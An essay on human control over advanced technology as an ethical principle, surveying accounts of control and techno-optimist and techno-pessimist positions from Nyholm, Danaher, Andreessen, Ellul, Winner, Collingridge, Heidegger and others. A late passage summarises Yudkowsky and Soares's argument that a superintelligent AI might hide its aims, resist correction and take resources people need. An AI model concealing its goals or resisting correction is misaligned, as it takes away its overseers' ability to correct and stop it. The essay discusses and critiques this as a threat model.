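# Human control over advanced technology as an ethical principle

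## What it means to control a technology

Human control over advanced technology is the ethical principle that, roughly, people should stay able to direct and stop the machines they build, and should answer for what those machines do. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers argue about it wherever a machine takes over a decision from a person, as in self-driving cars, automated weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) more broadly. The worry behind the principle is older than the term AI, which dates from 1955. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) cites Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. He also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

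What people would lose by losing control of a technology is less obvious than it sounds, as a car journey shows. Three people are travelling to the same railway station. One drives herself, one gives directions to a chauffeur, and one has typed the address into a driverless car and is reading the paper. All three chose where to go and will probably get there, so in some sense each of them controls the journey. But if a child runs into the road, they can't all respond in the same way. The driver can brake. The chauffeur's passenger can shout, but has to hope that the chauffeur hears and agrees. What the passenger in the driverless car can do depends on the manufacturer, which may have provided a stop button, a voice command, or no way to intervene until the next exit.

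Nyholm uses the driver and the chauffeur to show that control can be more or less direct. He also points out that nobody can simply will a bad mood away, but someone who knows that jazz or a run in the forest usually helps can control the mood indirectly. Control is also more robust the wider the range of circumstances in which it holds. A skilled driver can control the car even in bad weather or when tired, while a poor driver can do so only on a good day. More direct control is not always more robust. A nervous learner controls the car directly but loses control in the first heavy rain, while someone with an excellent chauffeur has indirect control that holds in almost any conditions.

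Control also has several dimensions, and Nyholm names five without claiming that the list is complete:

1. whether the thing matches one's values, wishes or instructions;
2. whether one understands it, and in how much detail;
3. whether one can monitor it;
4. whether one can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily;
5. whether one can change it, update it or stop it.

The passenger in the driverless car may have a high degree of matching, since the car goes where she asked, but very little understanding. She can monitor a little by looking out of the window. The driver does better on most dimensions, though few drivers understand how their gearbox works. Maximum control requires having every dimension in full, in all circumstances, which is rare. More often the dimensions are divided among different people. An engineer understands the car, a company monitors the fleet, and a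 passenger gives the instructions. Many people can then each have a little control without anyone having much, and Nyholm adds that they may not even belong to one well-run organisation with a clear division of responsibilities. Some AI systems are harder still to control, because nobody can fully follow the patterns inside their artificial neural networks, and because control that works in a laboratory may fail outside it.

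Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes controlling something from causing it by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't control it after letting go, whereas someone who flies a model plane by radio can steer it until it lands. People who release a technology they cannot recall or alter are in the stone-thrower's position, however much of it they designed.

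Control also does not require constant activity. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the example of a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. In Carter's retelling, the driver, Al, likes the speed and direction and never intervenes. On Frankfurt's account Al is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. The second condition is demanding, and a person who is formally in charge of a vehicle can fail to meet it. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian, the first death of its kind. On Nyholm's reading, the safety driver seems not to have had enough control over the car to prevent the death.

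### One device, a whole technology, and who decides

These examples all concern a single vehicle. A driver could have perfect control of her own car but no say in how many cars her city has, or in who decides that. So it helps to distinguish three levels of control: over one device or act, over the course of a whole technology, and over who gets to decide.

Wiener's worry is about control at the level of the device. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* sets out the conditions under which Wiener argued that a machine can learn to outplay its own designer at a game. Someone must be able to list the legal moves, an unambiguous measure must score them as better or worse, and the machine must be able to adjust its play to score higher. None of these conditions requires the machine to have a mind. Engineers who accept this diagnosis usually look for better ways to specify what the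 machine should do, predict what could go wrong, and limit the damage when it does.

People have sometimes controlled the course of a whole technology, which is different from controlling a device. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the ozone layer as an example. People detected that chlorofluorocarbons were thinning it, agreed to ban them, and enforced the bans, and the layer has gradually been recovering. The *Varieties* essay describes a less successful case from the armed forces. Militaries buy information technology to become more flexible, but then generals cannot resist using it to command corporals by video link. Fighting speeds up until human operators struggle to follow it, and analysts advise handing still more of it to machines. Nobody chose this overall direction, even though every officer may have firm control of every device.

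Control is also a matter of who decides. Ian Barbour, a scholar of science and religion, opens the Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology* with C. S. Lewis's remark that what people call man's power over nature turns out to be power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument. One of Barbour's examples is the spinning mule, a machine that helped to break the unions of skilled textile workers in nineteenth-century England. The mill owners had ample control over the mule, and a better brake or a clearer manual would not have helped the spinners. Safeguards on a device can leave the other two levels untouched, which is one reason people who all say they favour human control can ask for quite different things.

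### Control over a thing and being in control

So far control has meant a relation between people and something else, such as a car, a technology or a decision. Chin and colleagues think this misses what people mostly care about. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Although he has control over his fields, he is not in control of whether he eats. They therefore define being in control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This definition rules out goals such as faster-than-light travel, which is not attainable; winning the lottery, which is possible but not reliable; and tomorrow's sunrise, which is reliable but a foregone conclusion.

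On their account, being in control takes four things:

- A person or group must be able to set goals, and to re-set them when circumstances change.
- There must be a working control loop, in which something senses the situation, something decides, and something intervenes, over and over.
- The system that does this needs enough capacity to cope with whatever its surroundings throw at it. The cybernetician Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks that capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year.
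- Where the system has parts with goals of their own, those goals must fit the larger one well enough.

The paper's running example is a delivery company that sets routes and pays bonuses to align its drivers' aims with its own, but leaves them to handle the truck. Control is therefore always by somebody and of some goal. The paper expresses this as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for pursuing it and returns "yes" or "no". For the company, the function can return "yes" for parcels arriving on time and "no" for how drivers take a corner, even though on-time delivery depends on how they drive.

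Someone can be in control without having control over each thing involved, and can stop being in control without losing control over any particular thing. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock where he wants it without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues mention an example of the second case, in which courts are overwhelmed by fake evidence made with AI. The judges never had control over any AI system to lose, and no machine took control of anything, but the courts are less able to do their job.

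The definition is so broad that missing a train counts as losing control. The paper accepts this and focuses on whether people can recover from the loss. The definition also implies that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without direct control over AI systems, a conclusion that defenders of human control should treat with some care. As long as the driverless car reliably takes its passenger where she asks, she sets a goal and achieves it. But being in control includes being able to re-set goals, and if she changes her mind halfway, she can do that only if the car accepts a new destination or lets her out. Being in control therefore requires some control over the technology, at least where people have no other way to get what they want. It seems best, then, to keep both ideas, because being in control is most of the reason for wanting control over a technology, and control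 over the technology is what people can demand of those who build and run it.

### The principle, and the positions around it

The phrase "human control" needs pinning down because people agree on it so easily. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026), a study of online communities that have formed around AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), found the phrase working as a common reference point while its practical meaning diverged sharply from one community to another. Here human control means the ability of people to direct, understand, monitor, correct and stop a technology, an ability that comes in degrees. The principle can then go into one sentence:

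> People should keep control over the advanced technologies they build, in proportion to the harm those technologies could do, and should answer for what the technologies do.

Philosophers of "meaningful human control" define control more precisely through two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the right human reasons. The tracing condition requires its results to lead back to someone who understood the system.

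The principle of human control can be met without a person approving every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that fixed limits on what a system may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can all preserve control, provided that the people responsible have enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way of stopping the activity. Approval can even be worthless, as when a person signs off a decision that she has no means of evaluating. Similarly, an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

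The principle does not require technology to obey every order. Nyholm borrows a case from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which a self-driving car obeys a passenger's command to stop in the middle of a highway and causes a major crash. The principle also does not promise total control, which Chin and colleagues argue nobody can have over anything. It leaves open who should hold control and whether control is always good, though Nyholm denies that it is.

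People who disagree about the principle usually disagree about technology more generally. The philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. Techno-utopians hold the strongest form of this view and are nearly certain that technology will bring a far better world. Techno-pessimists think that technology, on the whole, helps the bad prevail or escapes human direction. Qualified optimists think that advanced technology can do great good provided that people and institutions keep control of it, so human control matters more to them than to the other two groups. Utopians can regard it as unnecessary or as an obstacle to progress, and pessimists may doubt that it is possible.

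Barbour divided the field somewhat differently in the early 1990s, into people who see technology as a liberator, as a threat, or as an instrument of power. Each group has a different idea of who is in charge. Those who see a liberator tend to think that science produces technology and technology improves society, while consumers steer it through the market and governments step in only for the worst risks. Barbour quotes the slogan of the 1933 Chicago exposition, "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms." Those who see a threat often think that nobody is in charge, because technologies lock together into a system with its own momentum. Barbour objects that this view lumps very different technologies together, and that people who are convinced they are powerless will not act.

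Barbour sides with the view that technology is neither good nor evil in itself and that its effects depend on the social setting. Designers build particular purposes into it, and other purposes would have led to other designs. In the 1960s, Western experts in India and Bangladesh recommended large drilling rigs and imported diesel pumps for wells. Two in three of these pumps were out of order by 1975, since the people who relied on them had neither the training nor the repair services to maintain them. Politics can change such choices. Barbour says public opposition mattered as much as rising costs in stopping plans for new nuclear plants in almost all Western nations.

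This is close to qualified optimism, a phrase Barbour uses for the attitude he finds in the Catholic tradition after Aquinas. But the two can differ. Someone who sees technology as an instrument of power may conclude that the spinning mule was under firm human control from the beginning, and that the trouble lay in who controlled it.

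## The techno-utopian case

The spinners lost work to the spinning mule, but their descendants live far longer and earn far more than they did, and techno-utopians credit technology for this. Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape, sets out their view in his much-discussed *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology causes. His examples include the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation and indoor heating as the answer to cold. He thinks free markets sustain this progress in an "upward spiral" in which inventions lower prices, leaving people with money to spend on other things, and that spending pays for the next inventions. He expects AI to speed up the spiral until the Earth can support 50 billion people or more and their descendants settle other planets. He also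 thinks most of the gains go to people other than the inventors, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create.

Andreessen denies that he is a utopian, though he puts the denial under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". Meyer (2023) was unconvinced, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, sums up the accelerationist outlook as "dangers behind, utopia ahead". A way of measuring optimism would help settle whether the label fits.

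### Grades of optimism

Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* defines techno-optimism as the view that technology helps the good prevail over the bad. This requires more than improvement. If the world is mostly bad and everyone gets an extra ice cream every week, the world is slightly better but still mostly bad. Danaher uses "technology" to mean everything a society's technological production turns out, because optimism about penicillin alone would be too narrow to be much of a philosophy.

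Techno-optimists can differ about how far the good prevails, how sure this is, and how much of it is due to technology:

| Grade | How far the good prevails | How sure it is | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a small margin | Possible | Important, but not decisive or sufficient |

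One person's views can fall in different rows. Andreessen's view on distance belongs in the top row, and his view on the role of technology, which he calls perhaps the only cause of growth, is close to it. He is less consistent about certainty. He writes that the upward spiral never ends, but also that people with bad ideas are holding it back.

To defend any of these grades, Danaher argues, a techno-optimist needs four premises:

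1. **Facts:** what the world is like now, or probably will be like.
2. **Values:** the criteria for telling good from bad.
3. **Evaluation:** judged by those values, the facts probably amount to the good prevailing.
4. **Technology:** technology probably plays a key role in making this so.

A techno-pessimist can use the same template to argue for the opposite conclusion.

### The record and the forecast

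The psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) may be the best example of the template applied to the past. Few people reject its values, which include long life, health, education, wealth and equal rights. The facts are measurements of these things over the past 250 to 300 years, which Pinker argues show great improvement. The evaluation is that the good now far outweighs the bad. Technology played a part, as better farming reduced hunger and better medicine saved children, though Pinker sees reason, science and humanism as the deeper causes. The evaluation is probably the weakest step, because great improvement does not by itself show that the good now outweighs the bad.

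In *Steven Pinker replies to our article on progress and meaning*, however, Pinker calls utopia impossible and dangerous to pursue, and says that people "clawed increments of progress out of an indifferent universe" and could lose them. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that the dangers of AI are real but thinks that talk of doom may do more harm than good. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he wants careful safety engineering that rests on independent oversight, accountability and human control.

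Danaher finds a bolder view of the future among the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their values overlap with Pinker's, but they want much more of each. David Wood writes about far longer lives, Ray Kurzweil about greater intelligence, and David Pearce about greater happiness. Their factual claims are predictions that the necessary technologies are close and will make the good prevail by a considerable margin. Kurzweil also proposes a mechanism, the Law of Accelerating Returns, by which technological advances build on earlier ones and so arrive faster and faster. Many transhumanists are gloomy about the present because everyone still ages and dies.

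The case for techno-optimism is strongest when it combines Pinker's record of the past with the transhumanists' forecast, because Pinker offers evidence without promising anything and the transhumanists promise a great deal based on things that have not happened yet. Combining them requires a further argument, since someone can accept the forecast of powerful machines and reject the claim that they will lead to a good outcome. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, expects that AI could soon contribute more to progress than the best humans in nearly every field. He also warns that people may lose control of it, and he wants the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable.

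### Why utopians distrust the demand for control

Andreessen's main objection to caution is that it kills people. He thinks AI could prevent many deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". The engineer Samuel Florman, whom Barbour quotes in the Gifford Lectures, argued more gently that people who turn their backs on technological change are declaring themselves satisfied with the world's present hunger and disease. Andreessen especially opposes the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. He blames it for stopping the United States from building more nuclear power stations.

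This is the utopians' best point. The victims of delay are easy to overlook, because nobody knows which patients a cure would have saved if it had come five years earlier. But the claim that every delay costs lives is false. Barbour notes that shipyards exposed their workers to asbestos in the early 1940s, and that the increased death rates did not become evident until the late 1960s. More caution there would have saved lives. Whether a delay costs lives overall depends on what the technology would have done in the meantime, which is what is in dispute. Even some people who want fast progress favour a slower pace at the frontier. Rao (2026) writes that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

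Another complaint is that central control blocks discovery. Andreessen takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can gather it. Thousands of firms in a market can each try something, and the failures go out of business, whereas a regulator has to guess in advance. The argument came up again in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for coordination to slow the most advanced AI. In PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), the policy writer Adam Thierer says history shows that technology has been "a friend of humanity", and that AI will be one too "if we allow it". He doubts that a government that owned half of the AI industry, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes, would develop very good AI, and he expects China to take the lead if America gets this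 wrong. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large firms can absorb the cost of complying with rules more easily than new competitors can. It also accepts that AI poses real risks, so people can distrust central control without being techno-utopians.

Hayek's argument is much stronger against a ministry that decides what everyone should build than against a rule that a machine must have a working brake, since an official can require a brake without knowing what the best machine would be. Barbour points out that market prices leave out many social and environmental costs, and that the luxuries of a few rich people can count for more than the basic needs of many poor ones. Optimists also disagree about who should decide instead of the public. Florman wanted citizens to defer to experts on complex technical questions, while Andreessen lists the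 "credentialed expert worldview" among his enemies.

Utopians also point out that earlier fears proved exaggerated. PJ Media's columnist recalls predictions that automation would cause 15% unemployment, and notes that there are now more jobs. The Blaze cites GPT-2, a language model that now looks primitive and did not destroy civilisation, though OpenAI withheld the full version in 2019 over worries about fake news, impersonation and spam.

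That is a fair reason to ask for evidence with the next warning, but not to expect the warning to be wrong, partly because a weak system's harmlessness is little evidence that a stronger one will be harmless. Some fears also fail to come true because people act on them, as they did when they banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Sceptics about AI have been wrong too. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) lists occasions since 2019 on which Pinker doubted that language models would improve much, after which they did. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is Pinker's opponent in this dispute and chose the examples, but IT之家 reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable the models would become and did not expect AI companies to release them so recklessly.

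### Five critiques, and what the optimist can reply

Danaher tests techno-optimism against five common critiques. The values critique challenges the optimist's values premise, and through it the evaluation. People disagree about what makes a life good, and a critic may think that a simple life is better than one with more income and more choice. The optimist can reply by showing that things are getting better on so many measures that critics will find their own values somewhere on the list, a strategy Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm". This works well against critics who care about health or education, but less well against those who care about human control, because lives can get longer and richer while people lose their say over the technologies they depend on. Andreessen agrees that machines take choices away from people when they make decisions for them, but thinks that the freedom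 material abundance brings more than makes up for it. He may be right, but people who value control highly may refuse that trade.

The treadmill critique challenges the same two premises. Schopenhauer thought that people who satisfy one desire move on to the next, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that whole societies likewise get used to new comforts and end up no more content. Danaher replies that this applies to little besides feelings of satisfaction: someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70, even if both are equally dissatisfied. Pearce goes further and suggests using technology to raise the baseline of happiness. Pinker denies that the treadmill cancels the gains even for happiness. He argues that more health, wealth, freedom and safety make people happier, though with diminishing returns. His critics Noah Carl and Bo Winegard raise a harder problem: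 people find meaning in being useful, and machines that outdo them could take that away. Andreessen agrees that people need to be useful, but he thinks human wants are infinite and so expects jobs never to run out.

Critics who call progress unsustainable attack the optimist's premises about facts, evaluation and technology together. In the environmental version, growth uses up finite resources and must eventually reverse. Optimists answer that technology lets people do more with less. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams, and by 2011 a can weighed 12.75 grams. Critics reply that total use matters. On those figures the saving disappears once people use about seven times as many cans, and by most measures total resource use is still rising. Danaher suggests three responses for the optimist: technology could support an economy that does not grow, new ideas could replace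 one resource with another, or people could fetch resources from space. In a more cosmic version of the critique, the universe will run down anyway. Danaher can answer only that some future technology might offer a way round this, which is weak optimism at best.

The irrationality critique is the most serious objection to techno-utopianism. It challenges the facts and technology premises by arguing that nobody can know what future technology will be like. Michael Keary found that people who model climate change often assume smooth technological growth, although past growth was uneven and owed much to luck. Others compare transhumanism to a religion. Danaher grants that the critique is "in a sense, unassailable", but replies that optimists can aim merely to preserve the good that already exists, that pessimists cannot see the future either, and that people who believe they can improve things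 are more likely to do so. These replies may well save a modest optimism, which Danaher goes on to defend, but none of them restores the near certainty that techno-utopianism requires.

The remaining critique, insufficiency, applies only to the technology premise. It holds that material technology cannot be enough by itself, since few people think the invention of the nuclear bomb was a reason for optimism. Danaher mostly agrees, but he replies that ideas are not enough either, since Leonardo's helicopter design never flew. A society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into working things. At present, markets select for profit, democracies for popularity, scientists for what other scientists can replicate, and regulators for compliance with rules. None of these selects directly for what is good. But if the outcome depends on how people select technologies, it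 depends on a kind of human control, and the utopian has to explain why the market should do nearly all of the selecting.

### Progress that nobody steers

Some utopians would answer that nobody needs to do the selecting. Danaher notes that techno-optimists tend towards determinism, the view that at least part of technological development is beyond human control. An optimist who thinks people are short-sighted and quarrelsome may find this reassuring, because people cannot spoil a process they do not control. The writer Kevin Kelly describes all technologies together as a superorganism, the "technium", with a momentum of its own. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of human beings seizing the tiller of evolution, but Barbour thinks that Teilhard's confidence lay in the ascent of the whole cosmos towards God.

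Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is open. But the upward spiral he describes has run for centuries without anyone directing it. These claims are consistent only if mastery mainly means speeding the process up and clearing obstacles. If his opponents can slow it down, as he fears, then people do have some control over the course of technology, and he is asking them not to use it that way.

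## The techno-pessimist case

In the 1950s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a process very similar to Kelly's self-propelled technium. Some optimists find the technium reassuring, but Ellul thought the process he described was destroying human freedom. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) writes of the technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

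People often treat three pessimist arguments about technology as one. Ellul and the political scientist Langdon Winner argue that technology follows its own logic and that people adapt to it. The philosopher Martin Heidegger thought the wish for mastery was itself the problem, so more control would only make things worse. Other pessimists accept most technologies but think a few are too dangerous to build, because control over them would fail and there would be no second chance. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. Of these pessimists, only Heidegger doubted that control is worth wanting. The others regard losing it as a disaster and doubt that people can have it, either over technology in general or over particular machines.

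### People who adapt to their machines

Ellul writes about "technique", his term for the search for the one best method of doing anything, in schools and government offices as much as in factories. Suppose a manager has two ways of doing a job, and tests show that one is more efficient. She will pick that one, and so would any competent replacement. Ellul denies that this is a choice, since a machine could do the same. If everyone decides everything this way, a society can move in a direction that none of its members chose.

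Ellul considers two ways in which people might regain control of technology, and rejects both. Engineers propose new machines to help people manage the old ones, but Ellul sees these as only more technique. Humanists want to give technology a better purpose. Ellul objects that engineers can work towards a purpose only if they can calculate with it, so somebody would have to change the purpose to suit the technique, by expressing human needs in numbers and leaving out whatever can't be measured.

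This argument is better than Ellul's tone of doom might suggest, and Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) gives an everyday example. American high-school students spent much of their final year practising for college entrance tests that a computer could score. The tests didn't measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would therefore stop valuing it, even though nobody had decided that writing mattered less. Winner calls this reverse adaptation, meaning that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have.

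Large organisations can also do this deliberately. A company meant to answer to the market can buy up its suppliers, dictate prices to smaller firms or sign long contracts that keep competitors out. If it is meant to answer to regulators, it can lobby to change the rules. Winner therefore doubts that it matters much who is nominally in charge. But he is more careful than Ellul. He denies that technology drives itself, and he describes the public's attitude as "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", which implies that people could still wake up.

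Technological determinism in its full form goes further than the version Danaher finds among optimists, holding that technology develops by its own dynamic and then moulds society to fit. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner calls the full form naive because it ignores the social and economic forces that shape machines. He is nearly as critical of the opposite view, that only those forces count, because taken literally it implies that technical things do not matter at all.

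The evidence for determinism depends partly on how closely one looks. Barbour, in The Gifford Lectures, cites a survey of journal articles which found that philosophers, and historians who trace broad trends, often claim that technology determines history. Scholars who study one technology in detail usually find many interests competing over its design. The winning design may look inevitable in a broad history because the losing ones are left out. Ellul's own book also shows how badly people can misjudge where technology is going. He reports that eminent scientists predicted in 1960 that the year 2000 would bring routine trips to the moon, entirely synthetic food and a ban on natural reproduction, none of which happened.

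Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor writing in *Palladium Magazine*, replies to the determinists that technology has only the purposes people give it. He says that if people become cogs in a machine, they can build cogs to replace themselves or build a new machine. People who build machines can do this, but the high-school students could hardly design another exam. Zimmerman's "we" includes both inventors and the people who have to live with their inventions, though Winner argues that these are usually different people.

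Barbour warns that people who think they are powerless will not act, and this applies even to powerful people. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences.

### Too early to know, too late to change

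Winner suggests that "technological drift" may be a better name than determinism for what usually happens. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained how a society can drift even if technology has no logic of its own. He argued that by the time people know what harm a technology does, they have lost much of their power to change it, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily because few people use it and nothing else depends on it. But they don't yet know its effects, since many of these appear only when large numbers of people use it. As the technology spreads, its effects become clearer, but people also build their businesses, habits and machines around it, so changing it means changing all of those too.

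The snowmobile put the Skolt Lapps of northern Finland in this position in the 1960s. Winner takes the story from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and herders soon saw that it would let them do the annual reindeer roundup in a single operation. Any family could easily have refused it at that stage, but nobody had a reason to, because the effects were still several winters away.

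With snowmobiles, the herders no longer needed to spend the winter close to their animals, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds produced fewer calves, possibly because the machines made pregnant females run too hard. Families who couldn't afford the machines and their upkeep sold their animals, and some herders became wage labourers. A very equal society quickly became an unequal one. The Skolts hadn't chosen any of these effects when they chose the snowmobile, and by the time everyone could see them, going back to skis and dogsleds would have meant taming the reindeer again.

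Winner argues from cases like this that, in a democracy, interest groups may form too late to protect their members. People organise only once they know that something threatens them, and by then they may be able to ask for little more than compensation.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, because people would remain ignorant of the most important effects. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, by watching for mistakes, preferring technologies whose failures are cheap to repair, and keeping alternatives available in case the preferred option turns out badly. For example, a few Skolt families might have kept tame herds for some years while others tried the snowmobile. Winner had already suggested similar rules: that non-experts should be able to understand a technology, that it should stay flexible, and that people should prefer technology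 that makes them less dependent on it. He was half embarrassed by these rules because he thought they sounded utopian, and he pointed out that existing technologies already occupy the space where people would have to build the new ones.

Correctability also requires sacrifices. The families who stayed on skis would have fallen behind at every roundup, and somebody would have had to compensate them. The dilemma is a matter of degree, though, because people sometimes foresee a harm early and sometimes remove a technology late. Governments banned the chemicals that caused the hole in the ozone layer, even though no scientist had anticipated the hole and the chemicals had already spread through a large industry.

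### Mastery as the fault

Heidegger would have seen all this advice as another attempt to master technology. He gave *The Question Concerning Technology* as a lecture in Munich in November 1953, according to Philosophy Now's *Heidegger and Faulkner Against Modern Technology*, and published it the next year. The lecture begins with the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end. Heidegger accepts that this view is correct, even of jet aircraft. It leads people to think that everything depends on handling the means properly, and their wish to master technology grows more urgent as it seems to slip from their control. But he asks what becomes of this wish if technology is more than a means.

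Heidegger also describes technology as a way of "revealing", or roughly, a way things show up for people. A peasant once sowed his grain and watched over it while it grew. The modern food industry sees the same field as something from which to extract the highest yield at the lowest cost. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine and let it remain a river, but the operators of a hydroelectric plant see the Rhine as a supplier of water power. Even a tourist who comes to admire the view finds a river that the holiday industry keeps ready for inspection. Heidegger calls things that show up only as supplies on call "standing-reserve". People can become part of it too. Zimmerman retells Heidegger's example of a woodsman who takes his orders from the timber industry, whether he knows it or not.

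If Heidegger is right, tighter control over technology could spread the outlook he found monstrous, in which things are there only to be used. Someone who wants a machine to be fully under control wants it to stand ready and deliver on command, which is how the operators of the hydroelectric plant in his example treat the Rhine. People might install every safeguard an engineer could think of and still see a forest only as timber and one another only as staff.

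Heidegger's distinction between old and modern technology is less clear than he suggests. He says that a windmill, unlike a power station, doesn't store energy, but medieval millers dammed streams to store water for their wheels. A defender can answer that Heidegger is describing a whole outlook, and that people could build a millpond without seeing all of nature as fuel.

The more important reply to Heidegger is that people can want control over a machine without wanting mastery over everything. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) interprets him as saying that freedom lies in being able to set technology aside when it is out of place, as people do when they put their phones away on a first date. Scholars dispute whether his own theory leaves room for this. To set a technology aside, people must be able to stop it, or at least do without it. A town that depends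 on its dam can't let the river flow freely again. Heidegger's argument is an objection to control as a general attitude to the world, but it doesn't weaken the case for a working off switch and may even strengthen it.

### When the first failure is the last

Collingridge's remedy assumes that people will still be there to correct their mistakes. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology had made this assumption unsafe. According to Barbour's summary in The Gifford Lectures, Jonas argues that traditional ethics dealt with consequences close at hand, whereas technology now affects people far away in time and place, and changes too fast for trial and error. The stakes are enormous and people are bad at predicting, so Jonas tells them "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

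A risk that could end a society needs different treatment from a risk of repairable harm. A society that takes a hundred separate gambles, each with a 1% chance of repairable harm, should expect about one such harm and can use the gains from its successes to repair it. If each gamble instead has a 1% chance of ending the society, its chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Taken literally, however, Jonas's rule forbids too much. He rejects policies that carry even a remote possibility of human extinction, but it is easy to imagine a remote possibility of catastrophe in almost anything. Refusing a technology can be dangerous too. Zimmerman points out that people may one day need to invent a way to avoid an asteroid impact. When there are prophecies of doom on both sides, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Choosing requires a reason to think that one of the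 disasters is likely, which means some account of how it would happen.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a techno-pessimist case in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves. An engineered germ, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading after a single release. He also thought that small groups could make such things with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large factories needed for a nuclear weapon. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had imagined technologies advancing rapidly and left out the institutions that shape them as they develop. Their reply is weaker for a germ that a few people could make in secret.

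Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by designing it piece by piece. The system may therefore end up pursuing something that only happened to accompany good performance in training. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners without calories. Engineers can notice an unwanted aim and retrain a system while it is weaker than they are. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system much more intelligent than people could conceal its aims, resist correction and take the resources that people need to live. Engineers would have to get the first such system right after practising only on systems too weak to overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore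 want an international ban on building superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring the most powerful computer chips.

A critic can dispute this argument at several points. The aims that come out of training might be close enough to the intended ones, or abilities might grow so gradually that the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one. Whether engineers could reliably shut down such a system is a separate technical question. Much of the argument depends on the claim that experience with weaker systems will not carry over, which is hard to test because no amount of good behaviour so far would count heavily against it. That should lower anyone's confidence in the claim in the book's title, but a ban could be justified even if that claim is false. If the chance of everyone dying were one in ten, most people would want to stop, even if stopping delayed cures for diseases.

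Joy, Yudkowsky and Soares criticize particular technologies, not technology as a whole. Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology* compares blanket verdicts on technology to a restaurant critic who condemns every restaurant in the world at once. These writers also want a great deal of human control. Because they doubt that engineers can control the device itself, they want governments to control the course of the whole technology.

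### Societies that refused

A ban can work only if societies are able to refuse a technology. Ellul writes in his book that the ancient Greeks deliberately kept technique within narrow limits, and he praises this as self-mastery. He would argue that no modern society could do the same, but the Amish do it on a small scale. Barbour notes in The Gifford Lectures that they have refused radios, televisions and even cars, and have prospered as farmers.

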